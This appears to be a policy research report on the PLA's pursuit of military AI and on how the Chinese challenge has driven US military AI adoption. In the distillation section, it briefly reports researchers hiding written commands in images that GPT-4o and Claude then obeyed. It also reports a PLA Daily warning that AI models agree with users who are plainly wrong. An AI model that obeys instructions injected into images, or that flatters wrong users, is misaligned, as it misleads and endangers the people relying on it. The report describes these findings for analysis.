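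- They cannot show whether a brigade in an exercise actually overrules its software.

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, found that most Chinese writers expect humans to stay in command, and that many draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Habit may also partly explain this expectation, since an officer trained in that tradition would probably say the same about any new weapon.

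### What Chinese experts doubt

Specialists writing for one another are often franker than newspaper columnists. For Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had different or unknown affiliations. Most of the authors believed that the United States was ahead. They described six main obstacles:

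- Data: China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper.
- Networks: Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. An intruder can also corrupt training data or algorithms, and the PLA may not know that anyone has broken in.
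- Sensors: Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, and ship-detection systems have trouble telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters.
- Standards: Developers build systems separately, in what one article called "scattered and chaotic conditions", so the systems may not work together.
- Testing: Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and China lacks agreed standards for the tests it can do.
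- Trust: Soldiers may ignore software that cannot explain its advice, or rely on it too much. Some authors feared that unreliable weapons would hit civilians or friendly forces, or even start a war.

To hit a moving ship, the PLA needs a satellite to distinguish it from merchant traffic, a data link to pass on its position before it has gone far, and software trained on peacetime exercises to recognise it despite enemy jamming and deception. If any step fails, the attack can fail. The PLA's plan to paralyse an opponent's whole operational system depends on many such sequences working at once.

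Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common doubt is among Chinese experts. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable but may exaggerate the doubts, since an engineer who calls for better sensors may just be describing the next step in the work. Some authors also stood to gain from describing weaknesses. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance called Chinese sensors inferior and then argued that the government should fund the companies that develop them. However, these authors were writing mainly for Chinese colleagues, whom they had little reason to mislead.

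Some of the doubts are now out of date. Several authors thought AI could not reason for itself, and today's models plainly can. But a better model does not supply combat data or protect a data link. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 PLA articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles still raise concerns about scarce real-world data, officers who do not understand AI well enough, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software has chosen to show. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up the observe-orient-decide-act loop or coordinate groups of machines. The PLA may be keeping its practical work in these areas secret.

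Most of the writers Bresnick reviewed feared that AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make crises harder to control, whereas Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers paid little attention to escalation or to losing control of AI. The studies' different samples probably explain part of this gap. Bresnick's search terms paired AI with "deterrence" and "strategic stability" as well as "weapon", which would have favoured scholars who study escalation. Wang and colleagues read 16 journals with PLA affiliations, where many authors work on kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it. If so, the people designing military AI systems may be thinking less about escalation than the people who write about deterrence.

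### Does the PLA expect too much of AI?

Takagi reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, of which 132 dealt with military AI, and found that the writers knew AI's weaknesses well. They discussed biased training data, enemy deception, weapons that escape control, and battles that move faster than political leaders can follow. This is evidence against the suggestion by some American experts that Chinese theorists overestimate AI because they overlook its weaknesses.

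They were optimistic anyway, because they judged AI by the new kinds of war it might make possible. One writer recalled that London in the early twentieth century had 300,000 horses and a manure problem that seemed impossible to solve, until cars replaced the horses. The writer suggested that AI might make many problems of conventional warfare irrelevant in the same way. Another article cited AI's high scores on American exams, including the bar exam, as a sign that it could surpass most commanders.

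Neither argument is very strong. An examination, unlike a war, has set questions and agreed answers, and nobody is trying to deceive the candidate. The comparison with cars works only if AI removes the PLA's main difficulty, a lack of combat data, but AI needs that data even more than human commanders do. The rapid improvement of AI models since 2023 supports the optimists, but mainly on what the models can do when they have good information.

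Takagi compared the risk to the air-power theory of the 1920s. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers believed that bombing cities could win a war without help from armies or navies. Takagi argued that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone in the Second World War, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. PLA writers say that "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war", and Takagi still took that ambition seriously because an army that works out a new way of fighting first can win quickly.

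PLA writers may also overestimate their own forces more than they overestimate AI. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says they often treat AI as a shortcut around the PLA's lack of combat experience. This may hide deeper problems in training and in cooperation between the services. A June 2026 article in PLA Daily, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned that AI models tend to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, and called this a "severe threat" to command. Inexperienced commanders would be the least likely to notice such mistakes.

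### The purges and the idea of replacing officers

The PLA's top leadership became less experienced in 2026. On 24 January the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department and was responsible for planning operations. Lim says they were the last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. On 28 August China removed both from the state CMC, the government counterpart of the party body, leaving two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo approved the handling of their cases on 21 September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official notice of their expulsion, gives only "serious discipline and law violations" as the reason.

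The remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim pointed out in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee, and took his failure to do so as a sign that he could accept the vacancies. The Central Committee met in October and promoted Zhang to the Politburo, but he was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Xi has begun to fill vacancies below the commission. Seating and insignia at a meeting in Beijing revealed new commanders for the PLA's regional theatres, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

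Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of PLA purchasing requests. Lim reports that they argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

The PLA's own criticism of its officers makes this plausible. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for tasks they often struggle with: judging a situation, understanding their superiors' intent, making decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Decision-support software could help with most of these, but Wang and colleagues listed the use of AI to address officers' shortcomings only as a possibility to watch.

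Commanders' weaknesses and Xi's distrust of them are also separate problems. Software that proposes a sound plan helps a loyal but inexperienced brigade commander, but it does not help with a capable commander whom Xi suspects of disloyalty unless it also limits what he can decide or reports on him. The Joint Staff Department was already calling for AI in command in 2016, so the purges did not create the interest in it, though they may have made AI more attractive.

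Lim replies that PLA Daily gives almost no support to replacing commanders, and argues that if Xi is replacing them, he is imposing this against the PLA's stated position. This part of his reply is not very convincing. PLA Daily belongs to the CMC, which Xi chairs, so its articles are poor evidence that the PLA resists him. The PLA could also affirm human command while its officers approved whatever the software recommended, because those officers would still have final authority in the sense that these articles require.

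Lim's second argument, about data, is stronger. Suppose that 60 of a brigade's 100 landing vehicles work, but its commander has watched his superiors disappear and reports 90. Planning software then gives the brigade a task that needs 90 vehicles and produces a precise timetable, which looks more reliable than a staff officer's guess. If the PLA also trains its models on such reports, they will learn from false figures.

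Lim limits this argument to systems that depend on human reports, such as records of readiness, supplies and personnel. Systems that analyze satellite images or sonar data are much less exposed to this problem. The PLA could therefore become good at finding American ships with AI while remaining poor at judging its own readiness to fight them.

The leadership evidently believes that officers falsify reports. The CMC's disciplinary rules of late 2025, which Lim cites, warn units against faking combat readiness or training results. The number of PLA Daily articles connecting data quality with AI rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, but Lim found none that linked the fear created by the purges to the data military AI would use. He accepts that writers may see the link and be unable to publish it. He also cites no PLA system that has failed because of false data. The PLA could catch some false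 reports by comparing them with engine logs or other sensor data.

Analysts disagree about how the purges affect the risk of war. Joel Wuthnow, in Lim's summary, considers the disruption temporary and expects the greater danger in the late 2020s. He expects commanders by then to have better credentials but less standing, so they may be unable to restrain Xi's optimism about a war. Planning software built on inflated reports would add to that optimism.

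The PLA is still investing in people. Morris and colleagues reported that on 29 October 2026 the defence ministry announced a reorganisation of military education that includes colleges for unmanned and intelligent engineering. Graduates of these colleges will need years to become experienced commanders, but the PLA can buy software much sooner.

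## What is the Chinese military buying, and who is ahead?

The PLA is trying to buy AI for almost every military task, mostly through small projects, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it works. The United States has more computing power, the best AI models and more combat experience, while China is better placed to mass-produce drones. These advantages matter in different parts of a war, so they cannot be combined into a single ranking.

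### What the PLA has asked for

The best public evidence comes from requests for proposals, in which PLA units describe what they want and invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown's CSET, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to find these requests in a larger collection of purchasing documents. The model also translated them into English. The researchers checked a sample of its work, read a large share of the requests themselves, and went back to the Chinese text for those they analysed.

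The study defined "AI-related" broadly to include hardware that might run AI and projects to collect or label data, so the figure of 9,000 includes much that supports AI but is not AI itself. Its analysis concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers.

Many of the requests are for decision-support systems. Some would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. One unit wanted a language model to watch the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Other systems are meant for battle, including one that could control more than 80 drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. No human staff could steer that many drones individually, so the software would have to divide up the work, for example by sending some to search an area and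 others to relay what they find.

The researchers found that many of the requests concerned the sea. To track ships, the PLA wants software that combines data from several kinds of sensor and learns normal traffic patterns from the position signals that most vessels broadcast, so that unusual movements stand out. Submarines send no such signals, and sonar has to find them by sound, which bends as it passes through water of varying temperature and salinity. The PLA has therefore asked for salinity maps, models that predict underwater temperatures, records of ordinary ocean noise, and software to recognise a submarine's sound against that noise.

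American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could attack an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan, so better Chinese detection would remove one of the main American advantages. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's effort to detect submarines. But ocean data also helps fishing fleets and weather forecasters, and Probasco and colleagues assumed a military purpose mainly because the PLA was the buyer.

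Other requests concern satellites, on which American forces in the Pacific depend. The PLA wants algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation and detect unusual behavior, and tools that detect and jam its signals. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article that draws on three years of requests, reports that some planned anti-satellite weapons involve small robots that latch onto a satellite and disable it. The evidence on space is harder to interpret than that on ships, because these requests are short and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects. Some of the algorithms may be ordinary orbital calculations without AI.

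The PLA also wants to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. One unit asked for a library of samples in at least ten languages, along with software to swap faces in videos and generate whole scenes with speech. In a crisis, an operator with such a library could alter a prepared clip of a Taiwanese official within minutes. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which suggests that the PLA does not intend to use these tools only on foreigners.

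Some requests are consistent with the leadership's distrust of its own forces. One unit wanted software to score personnel by the dangerous websites they had registered on, and another wanted a tool to look for signs of gambling in the payment records on people's phones. It is often unclear whether the targets would be soldiers or civilians, but if they are soldiers, the PLA wants to use AI to monitor its officers as well as advise them.

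### What small budgets and short deadlines suggest

Many of the contracts were small and gave companies three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is probably trying many ideas cheaply and expecting some to fail. For instance, a naval unit could pay three firms for trial software that picks out warships in satellite images, test all three programs on the same images, and drop the worst two within a year.

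Another, less impressive explanation is that some units may simply be buying ordinary commercial products. Six months is long enough to adapt a face-recognition gate for a barracks but hardly long enough to build a new command system. Units that each buy what they need may also end up with systems that cannot share data, a problem Chinese engineers were already complaining about. Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some young firms that might have the newest ideas.

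The study has other limits:

- It covers only unclassified requests, so the most sensitive projects are probably missing.
- It has no counts by task or technique, because many requests were vague or combined several. The "concentration" on the sea is therefore the researchers' judgement, which readers cannot check against a number.
- The requests are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.
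- A request shows what a unit wanted. It does not show that a company delivered it, or that it worked.

The three researchers were less careful about the last point in Foreign Affairs, where they wrote that their analysis showed "the PLA is delivering". Their example was that the PLA is developing drone swarms, but developing them is still some way from having them ready for war. Their longer study said they could not tell how far the PLA was successfully adopting these technologies, which is the safer reading of the evidence.

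### Visible drones and a distant "command brain"

Nouwens (2025), of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, also concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has brought AI into its forces. She distinguished the AI that observers can already see, mainly in unmanned systems, from the AI-enabled command system that PLA researchers expect next. She considered this system a distant prospect, although it is central to the PLA's idea of intelligentized war.

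A "command brain", as Nouwens calls the eventual system, would have to draw on reports from the whole force, judge what the enemy intends and propose a plan that several services can carry out together. A drone, by contrast, can be useful by itself, and its makers can test it on a range. Better simulations would provide more data for training a command brain. Nouwens listed political risk as a serious obstacle, along with the problems of data, reliability and talent that Chinese experts had described.

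The purchasing requests are consistent with her account. Software that tracks a ship or controls a group of drones could become part of a command brain, but a collection of such tools is not yet one. Parades also give a misleading impression of the PLA's progress, because they can display new drones but not a command system.

Nouwens suggested watching Chinese companies for signs of progress, because if they succeed in using AI for complicated decisions, the PLA may be able to adapt the technology. This indicator is sensible but limited, since a delivery company learns every day which parcels arrived late, while the PLA has no comparable record of which battle plans failed.

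### How the PLA uses commercial and American models

The PLA publishes its requests partly because its traditional suppliers, the state-owned defence conglomerates, have struggled to develop the technology it wants. Open requests reach companies that have never worked for the armed forces. This is military-civil fusion in practice, and much of it looks like an ordinary market in which firms compete for the PLA's money. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul reported that the government also uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage companies to adapt civilian products for defence.

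The Chinese state can apply more pressure in a crisis. Ha (2026) judged in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War) that China was probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes. The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, from December 2025, is more cautious. It says military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to bring private breakthroughs into military systems (quoted in DefenseScoop, *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, 2025).

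Language models are the clearest case. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models, so a PLA unit can download one, train it further on military documents and run it on a closed network without asking the developer. Some PLA requests named models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan had worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses a DeepSeek model. An annex of the House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese AI (2026) covers another developer, Zhipu, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

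PLA researchers have also used American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* described an earlier case in which defence researchers adapted Llama, an open model from Meta. In *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025), Haver judged that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had very likely built intelligence tools with both Chinese and foreign models.

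At the end of July 2026, after reviewing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Reuters reported a more roundabout method called distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted software to summarise military source code but could not safely send classified material to an American company. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise other code, trained a Chinese model on those summaries, and planned to run it inside military networks.

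*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), the Jamestown Foundation study that Reuters drew on, reports that the unit's researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between the two models' summaries. This is good evidence that the method works for one narrow task, but it does not show that the student could match its teacher at anything else. GPT-3.5 was also already an old model when the unit's paper appeared in 2025. Cheung points out that Chinese papers usually appear a year or two after the work, so they probably understate what the PLA can do now.

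Distillation is also a common industry technique, and much of its military value comes from making models small enough to run on portable hardware. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model to run on a drone. The drone could then analyse its own video and continue towards a target after jamming cut its link to the operator.

Cheung also found that Chinese researchers were studying American models as possible targets. A team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has military links, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and reported that GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude obeyed them. An army whose software reads battlefield images would have to worry about an enemy painting instructions on a decoy. Overall, Cheung judged that distilling Western models plays an important but "not decisive"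 part in Chinese AI.

### Computing power and chips

The United States has a clear advantage in computing power, according to Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* notes that China still needs foreign chips for its most demanding AI work. American export controls restrict China's access to these chips, but the PLA has looked for advanced ones designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. It has also requested DeepSeek models, which would let it benefit indirectly from American hardware because DeepSeek used that hardware to train them.

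Some restricted chips have reached institutions close to the PLA. A March 2026 Reuters headline, included in a Hoover Institution reading list, reports that Chinese universities with military links bought servers containing them. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a December 2026 Fortune commentary, alleges that Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That figure combines civilian and military buyers, so it gives little idea of how much computing power the PLA has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws.

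Chinese users can also rent chips in other countries over the internet without importing anything. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access.

Export controls are better at slowing Chinese AI companies than at keeping chips from the PLA. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but a trained model that detects ships in satellite images can run on a few, so smugglers might be able to supply a naval headquarters even if they could never supply a large data centre. The controls affect the PLA mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses, and Probasco and colleagues argued that relaxing them would make the PLA's work easier.

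The controls can also push those companies towards the state. David Lin wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that DeepSeek, which had once avoided state money, was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. DeepSeek was looking for investors who could provide computing power, and it had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. A company that depends on the state for computing power is less able to refuse military work.

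Computing power is therefore a good guide to who can train the best general models, but not to who would find a ship first. It could become much more important if AI systems take over building better AI, because the side with more chips could run more of these systems as researchers. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds put this possibility at the centre of the debate over controls. They expect Washington to settle somewhere between bargaining the controls away and enforcing them strictly.

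### Frontier models

American companies also have the strongest models, but their lead is smaller than in chips. The Pentagon's report said that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in 2024. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that Chinese developers were working close to the frontier despite their shortage of computing power. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it was on par with leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

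American officials attribute part of this progress to copying. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make Kimi K3, but Moonshot denied it. Cheung cites a test by Chinese academics in which answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. These answers suggest copying but don't prove it, because a model can also pick up the wrong name from the many chatbot transcripts on the web.

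For a military planner, how a rival's model became good matters far less than whether copying can put China ahead. CNAS described distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, as helping China to be an even faster follower. A developer will usually struggle to surpass the original model through distillation alone.

A lead of several months in AI models helps in cyber operations, where a stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses. It matters less in logistics and translation, where both countries already have models that are good enough. The lead does not help a military that cannot use the models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon cut itself off from one of the leading American developers by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

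### Talent, data and combat experience

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul gave the United States the advantage in technical talent as well, but China's civilian AI industry is very large. Wang's *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探* is a study from Taiwan's defence research institute of how military-civil fusion serves military AI. According to Chinese figures it cites, 360 Chinese companies had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, the most of any country. This count measures activity rather than quality, since many of the models may be minor variations on one another.

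An armed force also needs people in uniform who understand the software. A large pool of civilian engineers can help the PLA build a tool quickly, but it does much less to help a brigade commander recognise when the tool is wrong. CEPA doubted whether the PLA has enough uniformed personnel with this understanding and suggested that the PLA's centralised decision-making could limit the benefit of decision-support systems.

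Data is harder to compare because each military task needs different data. Military AI needs material that is not on the internet, such as classified pictures of weapons and recordings of signals from particular radars. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul said the PLA lacks many of these data sets, and PLA writers have described a similar lack of combat data. But the PLA can collect a good deal of data in peacetime. American warships regularly sail through the waters around China, giving the PLA opportunities to record their appearance and radar signals.

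China may therefore have good data for finding American ships but poor data for predicting how an American admiral would react to losing one. Data is probably a better guide to performance on a particular task than the number of chips or models, but neither country publishes what data it has.

The United States clearly has more combat experience than China. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, is named after a Chinese phrase for the complacency of an army long at peace. The researchers consulted soldiers, sailors and pilots from countries including Japan, India and the Philippines who had met the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. They can judge how well a Chinese crew handles its ship, but they have not seen one under fire.

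Forces that have used targeting software in a real campaign have an advantage, because they know how often it was wrong and how the enemy tried to fool it. But past wars do not always prepare an army for the next one. Russia had fought in Syria for more than six years before it failed to take Kyiv in 2022. Most recent American experience is against opponents who could not sink a carrier or shoot down a satellite, whereas China could do both.

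### Drone production and the speed of adoption

China has the advantage in manufacturing. It makes most of the world's small civilian drones and many of their batteries and motors, and the PLA has asked for large quantities of cheap drones. The advantage may extend beyond drones. A Washington consultancy has calculated that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

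Production matters most in a long war, when both sides have to replace the drones they lose every day. It matters less in the first week of a war over Taiwan, because many small drones cannot fly across the strait and would have to be carried within range. American forces would have to carry theirs much farther. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also concluded from the war in Ukraine that training operators quickly and avoiding attacks on friendly drones matter as much as what the drones can do.

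The last measure is how quickly a prototype becomes something that troops use. The PLA's short contracts seem fast compared with American purchasing, which the same three researchers called glacial, although Congress and the Pentagon have begun to change the American process. But the length of a contract measures only the time to a prototype. A unit then has to test the software, connect it to other systems and train people to know when to rely on it. Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers treat this integration as the key to intelligentization.

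The United States is ahead in known military use of AI, since its forces have already used it in real campaigns. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* (2023) reported that most Chinese analysts seemed to think the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. Much may have changed since then, but there is no public evidence that the PLA has overtaken the United States in military use of AI.

How quickly a military adopts AI is probably the best single guide to its strength, because troops can fight only with what they have and know how to use. It is also the measure on which outsiders have the least information about China. Chips and models get much more attention, perhaps because they are easier to count.

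### Why "who is ahead" has no single answer

China and the United States have partly different goals for AI. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and care more about putting AI to use (Chan 2026). This describes government policy, and some Chinese scientists, such as Zhu Songchun, do want general AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that limits on the industry have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Ranking the two countries by their best models would therefore judge China on a goal that its government may not consider the main one.

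The answer also depends on how long a war would last. In the opening days of a fight over Taiwan, China would be close to home and could use sensors it had placed in advance, while the United States would depend heavily on its submarines. After six months, factories and chip supplies would matter more. Analysts can therefore agree on the facts about both forces and still disagree about who is ahead because they expect wars of different lengths.

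Current strengths may not last, either. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticised Americans for focusing on what gives them the lead today and overlooking how China will use its own strengths as the technology changes. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul expected technical advantages to be hard to gain and quick to disappear, because each military studies the other and responds.

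An advantage in military AI depends on how the opponent responds. Probasco and colleagues advised the United States to counter China's new sensors with deception. A cheap decoy could make an expensive recognition model much less useful. If the PLA trains a model on years of pictures and radar signals from American destroyers, the US Navy can change how those destroyers look and transmit on the first day of a war. The PLA would then have to find out whether its model still recognised them while under attack.

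## How has the Chinese challenge been used to speed AI adoption in the US military?

Since 2014, American officials have cited China when seeking more money, new offices and looser rules for military AI, and they have mostly got them. The equipment has often arrived later than promised, and American forces have used it in combat only against opponents much weaker than China.

### From the Third Offset to Replicator

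In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, said that countries like Russia and China had been "heavily investing in military modernization programs to blunt our military's technological edge". American forces had spent those years fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. His response became the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses better technology to make up for an enemy's greater numbers. The United States offset the size of the Soviet army with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with stealth aircraft and guided weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 China had guided missiles that could reach American bases in the western Pacific, so the advantage from stealth and guided weapons was shrinking.

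Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, chose AI and autonomy as the next advantage and planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years. The strategy mostly produced organisations and experiments. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from technology firms, and in October 2016 three navy fighters released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. The strategy's name fell out of use after Work left office in 2017.

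Work had set up Project Maven that April. His order said the Pentagon had to use AI better "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but Maven's first task was to help analysts in the war against Islamic State, who had more drone video than they could watch. The team delivered its first software eight months later, in December 2017. Google supplied some of the AI but let its contract lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

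China became much more prominent in the argument after its State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017. That November, Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, told a Washington audience that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI the following year, with Schmidt as chairman and Work as his deputy.

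The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021. It warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission wanted American forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and Congress wrote many of its recommendations into law. The commissioners also devoted a chapter to testing AI and to whether its users would have good reason to trust it. Later officials had much less patience with these concerns.

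By 2023 the argument was also used to reject delay. When prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No." *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reported that he had said the same at other events.

The Replicator programme, which deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, was the most explicitly aimed at China. She said it would help overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon planned to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put the number fielded in the hundreds, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new group for autonomous warfare.

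Maven produced more than the other three efforts. It had a narrow task and analysts who needed the software immediately. Replicator had a larger budget and a clearer enemy, but no troops needed its drones for immediate combat. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that citing the Chinese challenge helps more with securing funding than with getting equipment into use.

### The memorandum of January 2026

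Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed three memoranda on 9 January 2026, including the Department of War's AI strategy. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explained them to defence contractors as an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed. Hegseth predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Liu Guozhi had made a similar forecast for the PLA nine years earlier.

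Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The conclusion does not quite follow, because in a race with no end in sight, an army can move fast for a year and lose its advantage the next. Hegseth also wrote that the United States was already ahead, and a leader usually has more time than a challenger to check its equipment, unless the lead is very small.

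The seven Pace-Setting Projects are meant to show the rest of the Pentagon how fast it should work. Besides Swarm Forge and Agent Network, they are:

- Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations for preparing against enemies that use AI.
- Open Arsenal, which is supposed to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". This is plausible for a jammer that needs new software and much less so for anything a factory has to make.
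- Project Grant, which would replace fixed deployments with changing pressure on an opponent and measure how the opponent reacts.
- GenAI.mil, the chatbot service for the Pentagon's staff.
- Enterprise Agents, which develops a standard way to build AI agents for office work.

Each project has one leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. He also told every service and major command to name at least three projects to follow the seven.

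Hegseth also wanted suppliers to make their latest models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. That is a short time to give a new model security approval and find its faults before staff rely on it. Suppose a command uses a model to summarise intelligence reports, and staff have learned that it tends to miss dates. The new version may handle dates perfectly but leave out the names of units.

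Hegseth called rules that slow experiments and fielding "blockers", including those on testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a law. For example, it can drop a field trial for targeting software if the Pentagon itself required the trial, but not if Congress did. Congress has been adding requirements. According to INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, both chambers' versions of the 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up AI governance and teams to assess its models, though they also required it to adopt commercial AI.

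The contract clause gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as weapons that fire without human approval. The new terms would prevent suppliers from setting limits beyond those in law. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over such limits.

In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intended, so many readers would think Hegseth was accepting AI that sometimes does something else. Officials also use the word to mean agreement between offices. That meaning fits a speech he gave three days later, in which he repeated the sentence just after complaining about committees that take months or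 years. He didn't define the word either time, so officials could cite the sentence to justify skipping safety tests or meetings.

Several less famous clauses could change behaviour more, because they decide who gets money. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission, and future funding will depend mainly on the results. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review. An office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also promised more computing power and special pay for technical staff, and told programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts, so that they can swap one supplier's component for another's.

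The services have begun to pass these orders down. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, told leaders to "dismantle barriers" in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which he issued partly under Hegseth's memorandum.

### Where officials name China

Hegseth did not mention China in the memorandum, writing instead of "adversaries" and "the enemy". He also did not name it when he presented the strategy at SpaceX's launch site in Texas on 12 January. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he contrasts a "peacetime science fair" in America with the "wartime arms race" of "potential adversaries", and warns of authoritarian regimes that copy American inventions and distil American models. When American officials complain about distillation, they usually accuse Chinese companies, so most listeners would probably have understood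 that he meant China.

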